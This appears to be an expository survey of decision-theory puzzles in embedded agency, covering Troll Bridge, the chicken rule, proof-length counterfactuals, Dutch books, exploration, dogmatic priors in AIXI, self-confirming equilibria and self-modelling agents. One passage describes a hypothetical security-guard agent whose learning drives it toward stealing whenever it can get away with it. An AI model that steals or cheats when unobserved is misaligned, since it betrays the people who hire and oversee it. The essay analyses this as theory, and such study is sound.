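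A commenter under *Troll Bridge* thought the reasoning was sane when put in plain words. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, so I had better not cross. Another suggested that these are the right conclusions for an onlooker. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is broken and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding whether to step onto the bridge, so it shouldn't treat its own step as evidence that its logic is broken. Similarly, Ruth would have crashed if she had evaluated pushing on as an observer would.

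Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion problem, in which an internal fault causes harm and also makes people more likely to do a harmless act. An agent that evaluates each act by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows will avoid the act in both cases. He calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he finds the usual set-up of the smoking case unsatisfactory.

### Refusing to risk a millionth

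An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better, because it can take a calculated risk. With a credence of 0.01 that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, the agent would assign crossing an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Demski's second agent is certain of everything it can prove, and follows these rules:

- If its credence that it will cross is zero, it crosses.
- If its credence that it will stay is zero, it stays.
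- Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if they are equal.

The first two rules are the chicken rule for credences. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. With P as before:

1. Suppose P is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. It crossed either because of the first rule or because crossing had the higher expectation.
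3. Since P is provable, the agent is certain of it. Crossing therefore has an expectation of −10, which is lower than 0, so this can't be why it crossed.
4. It crossed because of the first rule, so the troll blew up the bridge and it got −10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true, and by Löb's theorem P is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would pay −10, and it stays.

If the loss is one millionth instead of 10, crossing is a good bet when the chance of getting across safely is better than about one in ten million. But the proof still works, because −0.000001 is also less than 0, so the agent still refuses to cross.

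The agent needn't think that its logic is likely to fail. Suppose its credences are:

| What happens | Credence |
|---|---|
| It crosses because of the first rule, and the bridge blows up | 0.001 |
| It crosses because crossing looks best, and the bridge holds | 0 |
| It stays | 0.999 |

The agent's credence that the bridge blows up given that it crosses is 0.001 / 0.001, or 1. It is still 1 if we reduce both figures to one in a billion. The agent thinks an explosion is very unlikely, but only because it thinks crossing is very unlikely. Keeping every act's credence above zero makes the conditional expectation well defined, but doesn't make it a good guide.

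This is why the result is worse than caution. A cautious agent would cross if we made the loss small enough or the logic trustworthy enough, but no such change would make this agent cross.

### What the chicken rule contributes

Step 4 uses the chicken rule, which provides the only way the agent could have crossed, and the troll blows up the bridge in exactly that case. Without the rule, if crossing were provably bad, the agent would provably not cross. Every claim about the payoff of crossing would then be provable, which is the old spurious proof.

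Demski calls this a catch-22. The rule leaves the agent open to this spurious proof, but dropping the rule leaves it open to the ordinary ones, which are much more common than trolls. Replacing the rule with random exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random.

The same proof works if the agent crosses instead of staying when the expectations are equal, provided the troll counts that as a dumb reason too. According to Demski, the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. It doesn't have to know every logical truth.

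A troll that adapts to each agent could defeat any of them. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, gives two tests for whether a version of the problem is interesting. The agent must refuse to cross whatever it believed at the start, and we must still feel that it could have crossed safely. If a troll punishes everyone who lacks a record of safe crossings, nobody can build a record, and refusing is sensible. In the original problem, the only obstacle is the agent's own confidence in the argument.

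In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski illustrates the mistake with chess. You see that moving your queen into danger would let you force checkmate in four moves. But only poor players move their queens into danger, and a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so you decide against the move. When a reader pressed him, Demski conceded that this reasoning can be reasonable, because your skill may vary from day to day and a dubious move may be a sign of a bad day. He still objects to the circular form of the argument, in which the move looks bad only because you would play badly after it, and you would play badly after it only because it is a bad move. That objection seems right, and it applies to the agent that won't risk a millionth, because that agent has no independent evidence against the bridge.

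### Judging counterfactuals by the length of proofs

Another idea is to keep all the proofs and trust the short ones, as the agent with the two bills could safely do. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that when "if X, then Y" has a much shorter proof than "if X, then not Y", Y is what would happen if X were the case.

A reader of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* made a similar proposal to dismiss a conditional if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its first half or prove its second. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by tampering with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

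Eisenstat refuted Garrabrant's conjecture with a counterexample that involves no tampering. It uses the earlier agent that takes act 1 only if it can prove that act 1 yields 10. Whether act 1 yields 10 depends on whether arithmetic is consistent. The example is an earlier form of the Troll Bridge problem, without the troll. There is a fairly short proof that act 1 yields 0, but no proof that it yields 10.

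*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* identifies the step where the proof goes wrong, in reply to the objection that our intuitions about such odd cases are unreliable and that act 1 really would pay 0. The proof moves from the supposition that the agent takes act 1 to the conclusion that the agent's search must have found a proof, and from there to the conclusion that arithmetic is inconsistent. This reasons backwards from effect to cause, because the search causes the act. In a causal graph, we prevent such reasoning by cutting the arrows that lead into the act before we change it, but nobody had a good equivalent of this operation for logic.

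Comparing proof lengths can also fail when both proofs exist. Suppose the agent checks only proofs of up to n characters. The length of the proof that act 1 yields 0 then grows only about as fast as the number of digits in n. Any proof that act 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and take act 1, and the two proofs would contradict each other. With a limit of a billion characters, the wrong answer has by far the shorter proof. The longer proof isn't a good guide either, because it only runs through the agent's computation to show that the agent doesn't take act 1, and anything follows from the false premise that it does.

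*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed an amended version of the conjecture based on a "distance" between statements. Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

### Counterfactuals as information or as judgements

By 2021, Demski thought that two simple views of counterfactuals were both wrong. On one of them, the *inferential theory*, we work out what an act would lead to by reasoning as if we had learned that it happened. An agent with credences conditionalises on the act, and an agent that uses proofs adds it as an axiom. Almost any version of this theory fails in the Troll Bridge problem, because an agent that has proved "if I cross, I get −10" and then adds "I cross" has to conclude "I get −10".

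The *subjective theory*, which Demski learned from Eisenstat, treats counterfactuals much as probability theory treats credences. The probability axioms require a person's credences to be consistent, so that credences in rain and no rain, for example, add up to 1, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Perhaps we have tried too hard to find the one correct way to imagine a different choice, and should instead allow many sets of counterfactual judgements, subject to a few conditions. One condition is that if you judge that Y would be true if you did X, and you do X, then Y has to be true. You can therefore test any such judgement by doing X.

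At the bridge, the agent may now judge that it would get 10 if it crossed, even if it has proved the ordinary conditional "if I cross, I get −10". The proof no longer forces the agent to stay, so step 3 of the second argument fails. The agent doesn't need the chicken rule either, because this kind of judgement doesn't involve dividing by its credence in the act.

### The Dutch book argument

Demski rejects the subjective theory in this permissive form because it lets the agent's judgements differ from its conditional expectations. He argues that any agent with such a gap is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that it would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

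A small version of Newcomb's problem shows how a gap between conditional and counterfactual expectations can cost an agent money. The clear box contains $1, and the opaque box contains $10 if a perfect predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box. Suppose the agent is 50% confident that she will take both boxes. Her conditional expectation for taking both is $1. If she judges counterfactuals as causal decision theorists do, she thinks taking both would get her $1 + 0.5 × $10 = $6.

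A bookmaker has a ticket that pays the same amount as her winnings. He makes three deals with her:

| Deal | If she takes both boxes | If she takes one box |
|---|---|---|
| She sells him the ticket for $1.50, and they cancel the sale if she takes one box | +$1.50 | $0 |
| As she takes both boxes, she buys the ticket back for $5 | −$5 | $0 |
| She bets $1 at even odds that she will take both boxes | +$1 | −$1 |
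| Total | −$2.50 | −$1 |

She values the ticket at $1 in the first deal and $6 in the second, so both deals look profitable, and the third looks fair, but she loses money no matter what she does.

This example requires her to still be 50% confident when she buys the ticket back. A causal decision theorist could say that by then she should be sure she is taking both boxes, and should expect only $1. Supporters of the strong exclusion thesis would object at an earlier step, because two of the deals require her to have a credence about her own choice. So the example works only against agents that remain uncertain of their acts up to the moment of choice and are willing to bet on them.

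Demski considers his argument fairly damning and reports that Eisenstat came to agree with it. He concludes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, as evidential decision theory says, but evidential agents are the ones that won't cross the bridge.

### Agreeing in fact but not in a supposition

His way out is to require that the two expectations agree in real situations, without deriving one from the other. They can then come apart inside a supposition. Consider an agent that expects 10 from crossing on both counts, and run through the argument again. We suppose that "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is provable:

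| Value of crossing | Inside the supposition | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | −10 | 10 |
| Counterfactual expectation | 10 | 10 |

The agent acts on its counterfactual expectation, so even under the supposition it may cross because crossing looks good. That isn't a dumb reason, so the bridge holds and the agent gets 10. The supposition no longer makes itself true, so Löb's theorem no longer applies. The proof therefore fails and doesn't lower the conditional expectation. The conditional and counterfactual expectations in fact stay equal, so the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

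The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two values differ. Demski replies that the troll would then punish everyone who doesn't decide as evidential decision theory recommends. Since evidential agents don't cross, nobody could cross safely, and staying would be the right choice.

An easier way to block the proof is to let the agent's credences follow logic only loosely. Demski finds this unprincipled. Making the credences follow logic more closely would usually improve the agent's beliefs, but the agent would then stop crossing the bridge.

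In the example, the two expectations agree only because we stipulated that they do. Demski wanted a theory in which they converge as the agent learns, at least when it gets good feedback, but don't have to be equal at every moment. In 2021 he had not constructed one, though he thought the problem was mostly settled apart from the mathematics.

The small Newcomb problem shows why this is difficult. Suppose the agent mostly believes that the predictor's guess would have been the same whatever she did. She takes one box and gets $10. Her estimate for one box moves to $10, as it should, but her estimate for both boxes moves to $11, since she thinks she passed up an extra dollar. Her conditional expectation for taking both is $1, but she never sees what taking both would have paid on that round, so she may never correct the $11 estimate. Demski asked whether further axioms could rule this out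 without bringing back the Troll Bridge problem.

He also suggested building the theory on a new kind of conditional bet, which the bookmaker refunds if the agent doesn't do the act. The price of an ordinary conditional bet must agree with any proof of "if I cross, I get −10", but the price of the new kind would not have to, as long as crossing never turned out badly in practice. This departs further from the ratio formula than Rabinowicz's remedy, which abandoned the formula only for acts with zero credence. Demski thought such an agent would probably still need the chicken rule, since it can't learn anything from a bet that the bookmaker always refunds. But he expected the rule to be harmless at the bridge, because the agent might also have crossed for a good reason.

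## Learning the results of options that are never taken

An agent that never crosses a bridge never finds out whether it would have held. An agent that overrates an option will usually try it and discover its mistake, but one that underrates an option may never try it, and so never get the only evidence that would correct its belief.

### A belief that avoids its own test

Suppose an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill in each of 1,000 rounds. It knows that the five is worth $5 but believes that the ten is worth nothing, so it takes the five every time and ends up with $5,000 instead of $10,000. Because it never takes the ten, everything it sees is consistent with its belief. The ten is worth $10 all along, so the belief is false and not a self-fulfilling prediction.

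The usual remedy is *exploration*, which means taking an option that doesn't look best, by chance or on purpose, to learn what it brings. Suppose the agent takes the other bill with probability 0.01 in each round. The chance that it still hasn't tried the ten after 1,000 rounds is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

On average, the agent first tries the ten in round 100. If it believes the result, it switches to the ten. The delay and the later rounds in which it randomly takes the five cost it about $540 in total, compared with $5,000 if it never explores.

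An agent that holds its initial belief more firmly takes longer to correct it. Suppose it gives that belief the same weight as ten earlier trials that paid nothing. After k real trials, its estimate of what the ten pays is 10k / (10 + k), which is above 5 only when k is more than 10. Eleven trials take 1,100 rounds on average, so the agent may well run out of rounds before its estimate passes 5.

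Demski and Garrabrant add that exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could conclude that taking the ten pays 10 in exploration rounds and nothing in ordinary ones, and so keep taking the five in ordinary rounds. They suggest making the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which resembles the chicken rule.

### When a trial looks too dangerous

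An agent that plans ahead may not need to be forced. Let p be its credence that the ten pays 10 every time, and suppose it otherwise expects the ten to pay nothing. If it tries the ten in the first round and then keeps to whichever bill is better, it expects

p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × 4,995

If p is above 1/1,001, this is more than the $5,000 the agent gets from always taking the five. So even a very doubtful agent should try the ten once.

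But if the agent fears that taking the ten even once will leave it with nothing in that round and every later one, a trial is worth only p × 10,000, and p has to be above 1/2 for the trial to be worthwhile. The agent is less willing to test its fear when it expects the harm to last longer.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that this problem can keep even AIXI from ever learning to do well in some environments. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, and no computer could run it. It starts with a *prior*, its credences before it has observed anything, that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could generate. It updates these credences as it observes more, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

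Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. A policy's *value* is the future reward the agent expects from it, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem covers any policy that a computer could follow, any prior of AIXI's kind, and any number ε above zero. For each such combination, there is another prior of this kind under which the policy's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed the policy so far and the policy's value under the *original* prior is above ε.

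The policy could be "do nothing". The proof is short, and here it is with ε = 0.1:

1. Imagine an environment that behaves exactly as the original prior expects while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it gets zero reward forever.
2. Build a new prior that gives this punishing environment ten times as much weight as the original prior.
3. While the agent obeys, both make the same predictions, so no observation favours either and the odds stay at ten to one.
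4. Departing from the policy is therefore worth 0 with probability 10/11 and at most 1 with probability 1/11, which makes at most 0.091.
5. Obeying is worth more than 0.1, so the agent obeys.

Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. The agent deviates from the policy only if it comes to expect almost no reward from following it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that don't include the prior's own overall forecast. In that version, every environment has a punishing twin, and the prior gives the twin much more weight than the original.

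Such an agent can do worse than chance. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a string of 0s and 1s, and its dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right. Its average reward is 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. Given a choice of slot machines, it can stay forever at any machine that sometimes pays. In both cases, the agent still learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, and is ignorant only about the results of actions it doesn't take.

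One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. It succeeds at predicting digits because, as Leike and Hutter put it, it is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Agents also learn to do well if they look further ahead as time goes on and consider only environments where they can always get back to any earlier situation, which makes permanent punishment impossible.

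Dogmatic priors are hard to dismiss on the grounds that nobody would build an agent with one, although Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. AIXI's usual prior favours environments with short programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. Requiring a language that is easy to translate to and from some standard one may not exclude dogmatic priors. For ε = 0.01, translating in one direction takes only 7 extra bits, and translating in the other takes few if the policy is simple. We would also still have to choose the standard language. The theorem doesn't show that learners usually get stuck, but it does show that giving every possibility some credence and updating correctly isn't enough to prevent it.

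Adding exploration removes the dependence on the prior. Tor Lattimore designed a version of AIXI that explores in bursts, and its average shortfall from the best policy still open to it shrinks to zero in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions that, by its own predictions, are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. It could also eliminate the shortfall by falling into a trap, since the best policy still open to it there may be poor.

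Another method is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts on it for a while. If the dogmatic agent did this with its two hypotheses, it would pick the harmless one about one time in eleven and soon find out whether the punishment was real. If it was, the agent would have lost everything by checking. An observer can't tell a dogmatic agent from a prudent one while both obey, and the agent can't tell which it is without some safer source of evidence.

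### Unused moves in games

Game theorists met the same difficulty because a player's strategy has to cover situations that never come up. A *Nash equilibrium* is a forecast of every player's strategy that no player could gain by departing from, if the others did as forecast. Suppose Asha is thinking of opening a café next to Marco's:

| | Asha gets | Marco gets |
|---|---|---|
| Asha stays out | 0 | 4 |
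| Asha opens, and Marco shares the trade | 2 | 2 |
| Asha opens, and Marco starts a price war | −1 | 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Asha opens and Marco shares. In another, Asha stays out and Marco plans to start a price war if she opens. She does better by staying out than by facing a price war, and Marco loses nothing by planning one because he never has to start it.

Reinhard Selten proposed a way to exclude the second equilibrium in 1975. He supposed that a player's hand may tremble, so that every move has at least a small probability of being made by mistake, and then let these probabilities shrink towards zero. If Asha opens by mistake 1% of the time, planning a price war gets Marco 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 0 = 3.96, and planning to share gets him 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 2 = 3.98. Planning to share is better however small the chance of a mistake, so Asha should expect him to share, and she should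 open.

We can use Selten's method to work out what Marco would sensibly do, but Asha may not know it. In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player does what is best given her beliefs, and those beliefs need to be right only about what she observes. Suppose Marco would in fact share, but Asha thinks he would start a price war. She stays out, so she never learns that she is wrong. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because she would gain by opening.

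An onlooker would see the same events in Asha's case as in the Nash equilibrium with the price war. With three people, false beliefs can also lead to events that no Nash equilibrium would produce. Suppose Clara and Dan own a firm that is worth 1 to each of them. Either can go to court, where a judge will give one of them everything, worth 3, without knowing who brought the case. If each thinks the judge would favour them with probability 1/4, they expect only 0.75 from going to court, so they remain partners. But the true probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them would win with probability 1/2 or more and could expect at least 1.50. No Nash equilibrium keeps them together, because that person would go to court if they knew the true probability. They remain partners because of false beliefs, which they never test because neither goes to court.

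Whether learning removes such mistakes depends on what the players know at the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In their model, players repeat a game, know their own payoffs and see all past moves. Each player also starts with some credence in what the others will actually do, a condition called a *grain of truth*. If each player always chooses what is best given her beliefs, play eventually gets as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium.

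These players can still be wrong about moves that nobody makes. But everyone sees who made an unexpected move, so we can choose strategies for the others that would give that player the result she fears. Those strategies form a Nash equilibrium with the same visible play. This doesn't work for Clara and Dan because the judge can't tell who came to court.

The result no longer holds if the players also have to learn their own payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any environment and any fixed deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each player's policy look best to her and that her experience never contradicts. She only has to believe that doing anything else would be a catastrophe. In that setting, requiring everyone to do what is best given beliefs that fit the evidence rules out almost nothing.

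### What a random trial measures

An action's small probability can come from the wrong source. For example, the agent that turns right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits scored the right path at 10 − 100 = −90 and the left path at 5.

Exploration can correct this. Suppose that damage makes the agent turn right on a fraction c of its trips, and that we also make it turn right at random on a fraction e. Its score for the right path is then

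10 − 100 × c / (c + e)

which is better than 5 if e is more than 19 times c. If damage causes one right turn in a billion trips and exploration causes one in a hundred, the score is almost exactly 10. So exploration can be rare, as long as it is much more common than the damage.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a case that is harder to fix. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. He wants a guard that is honest enough not to steal even when it could get away with it. An occasional random theft may not put him off, because he may be unable to predict it or may see no point in punishing it. But if the agent normally steals, he won't hire it.

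To see what the agent would learn, suppose a shop hires guards by the day. An honest guard earns $100, and a guard who steals makes $150. If the agent's policy is to steal with probability s, the interviewer hires it with probability 1 − s.

| Probability of stealing | Average for an honest day | Average for a day it means to steal | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $99 | $148.50 | $99.50 |
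| 0.5 | $50 | $75 | $62.50 |
| 0.99 | $1 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

An agent that never steals earns the most on average. But in every row, stealing earns 50% more than honesty. An agent that starts by stealing 1% of the time and shifts towards whichever act has the higher average will therefore steal more and more, until hardly anyone hires it. Trying honesty at random won't correct this, because a known thief earns only $1 on an honest day.

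The agent's averages accurately measure what a theft earns a guard with a given policy, but they leave out how the policy affects the agent's chances of being hired. If the interviewer could also foresee each random theft, he would turn the agent away on exactly the days it was going to steal. Stealing would then average nothing and honesty $100, and the same learning method would make the agent honest. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether others respond to its policy or to the particular act.

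In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), James Bell and colleagues studied learners like this, which learn a value for each action, in environments that respond to their policies. They proved that if such an agent settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes looks best given that the agent has that policy. Never stealing fails this test, while always stealing passes only through a tie, since both acts are then worth nothing. They also showed that in some environments the agent can't settle on any of the best policies, and that in some it normally can't settle at all.

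### Agents that learn to predict themselves

The guard learns a value for each act but has no model of itself. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that model themselves. These agents consider hypotheses about a whole "universe", each of which predicts both what the agent will do and what it will observe. The agent updates on its own actions as well as their results, so its actions can be evidence about similar agents.

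These agents have act credences, which become accurate if the prior gave some probability to the universe they are really in. The basic version ranks its options by their conditional expectations, as evidential decision theory recommends, and ignores how likely it is to take each one. A simpler version looks only one step ahead and assumes that it will afterwards behave as it predicts. It could therefore underrate an unfamiliar action because it expects to follow it with mistakes, like the chess player with the exposed queen. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the simpler agent eventually plans almost perfectly if its expected behaviour isn't much worse after unusual actions than after usual ones. They also show that this condition fails for priors like AIXI's, but an agent that looks further and further ahead doesn't need the condition.

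The agent's model must give every action a nonzero probability to avoid dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a *grain of uncertainty*. A model can easily meet it by including one hypothesis under which everything happens at random. But as the agent learns its own habits, the probabilities of its other actions may shrink to zero. In that case, Meulemans and colleagues define the value of an untaken action as a limit, much as Selten did.

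The limit depends on which small probabilities we start from. Take the game between copies again, in which joint cooperation pays 2, joint defection 1 and lone defection 3. Suppose each is practically certain that both will cooperate, and let ε be the small remaining chance of a defection:

| How defections happen | Chance that the other cooperates if I defect | Value of defecting as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|
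| Both players defect together, with probability ε | 0 | 1 |
| Each player defects independently, with probability ε | 1 − ε | 3 |

In the limit, cooperation is certain in both rows. But cooperating, which is worth 2, is the better choice in the first row and the worse one in the second. The players cannot learn which row is right from rounds in which both cooperate, no matter how many they play.

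That depends instead on their prior. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play this game repeatedly, don't know that they are identical, and care only about the current round. Each starts with credence α that the other is an exact copy of itself, and credence 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same range of policies. With these payoffs, cooperating is better exactly when α is above 1/2.

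Suppose α is 0.1, and the probability that a randomly drawn policy has defected in every round so far halves with each of the first few rounds. Both agents begin by defecting. Defection is more likely from a copy, so each agent's credence that the other is a copy rises from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and, after four rounds, 0.64. They cooperate from the fifth round on. But if the prior makes constant defection so common that the probability of a random policy having always defected never falls below 0.2, the credence never gets above about 0.36, and they defect forever, getting 1 a round when they could have had 2.

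An agent without a model of itself can also learn to cooperate here if it gives enough credence to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves. It then believes that its cooperation *causes* the other player's. This is false, since the other player is a separate agent that moves at the same time. But as long as the two always act alike, they see nothing that contradicts this belief.

In this model, if the two agents explored to learn the result of defecting, a single random defection by one would show the other that they don't always act alike. The other's credence that it faces an exact copy would fall to zero, and it would go back to defecting. To keep cooperating while they explore, the agents would need hypotheses in which copies sometimes slip independently, and they would have to judge what they can infer from such a slip about a deliberate defection. Meulemans and colleagues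 think agents need robust exploration to correct false beliefs about untaken actions, but they leave open how to adapt it to agents that treat their own actions as evidence.
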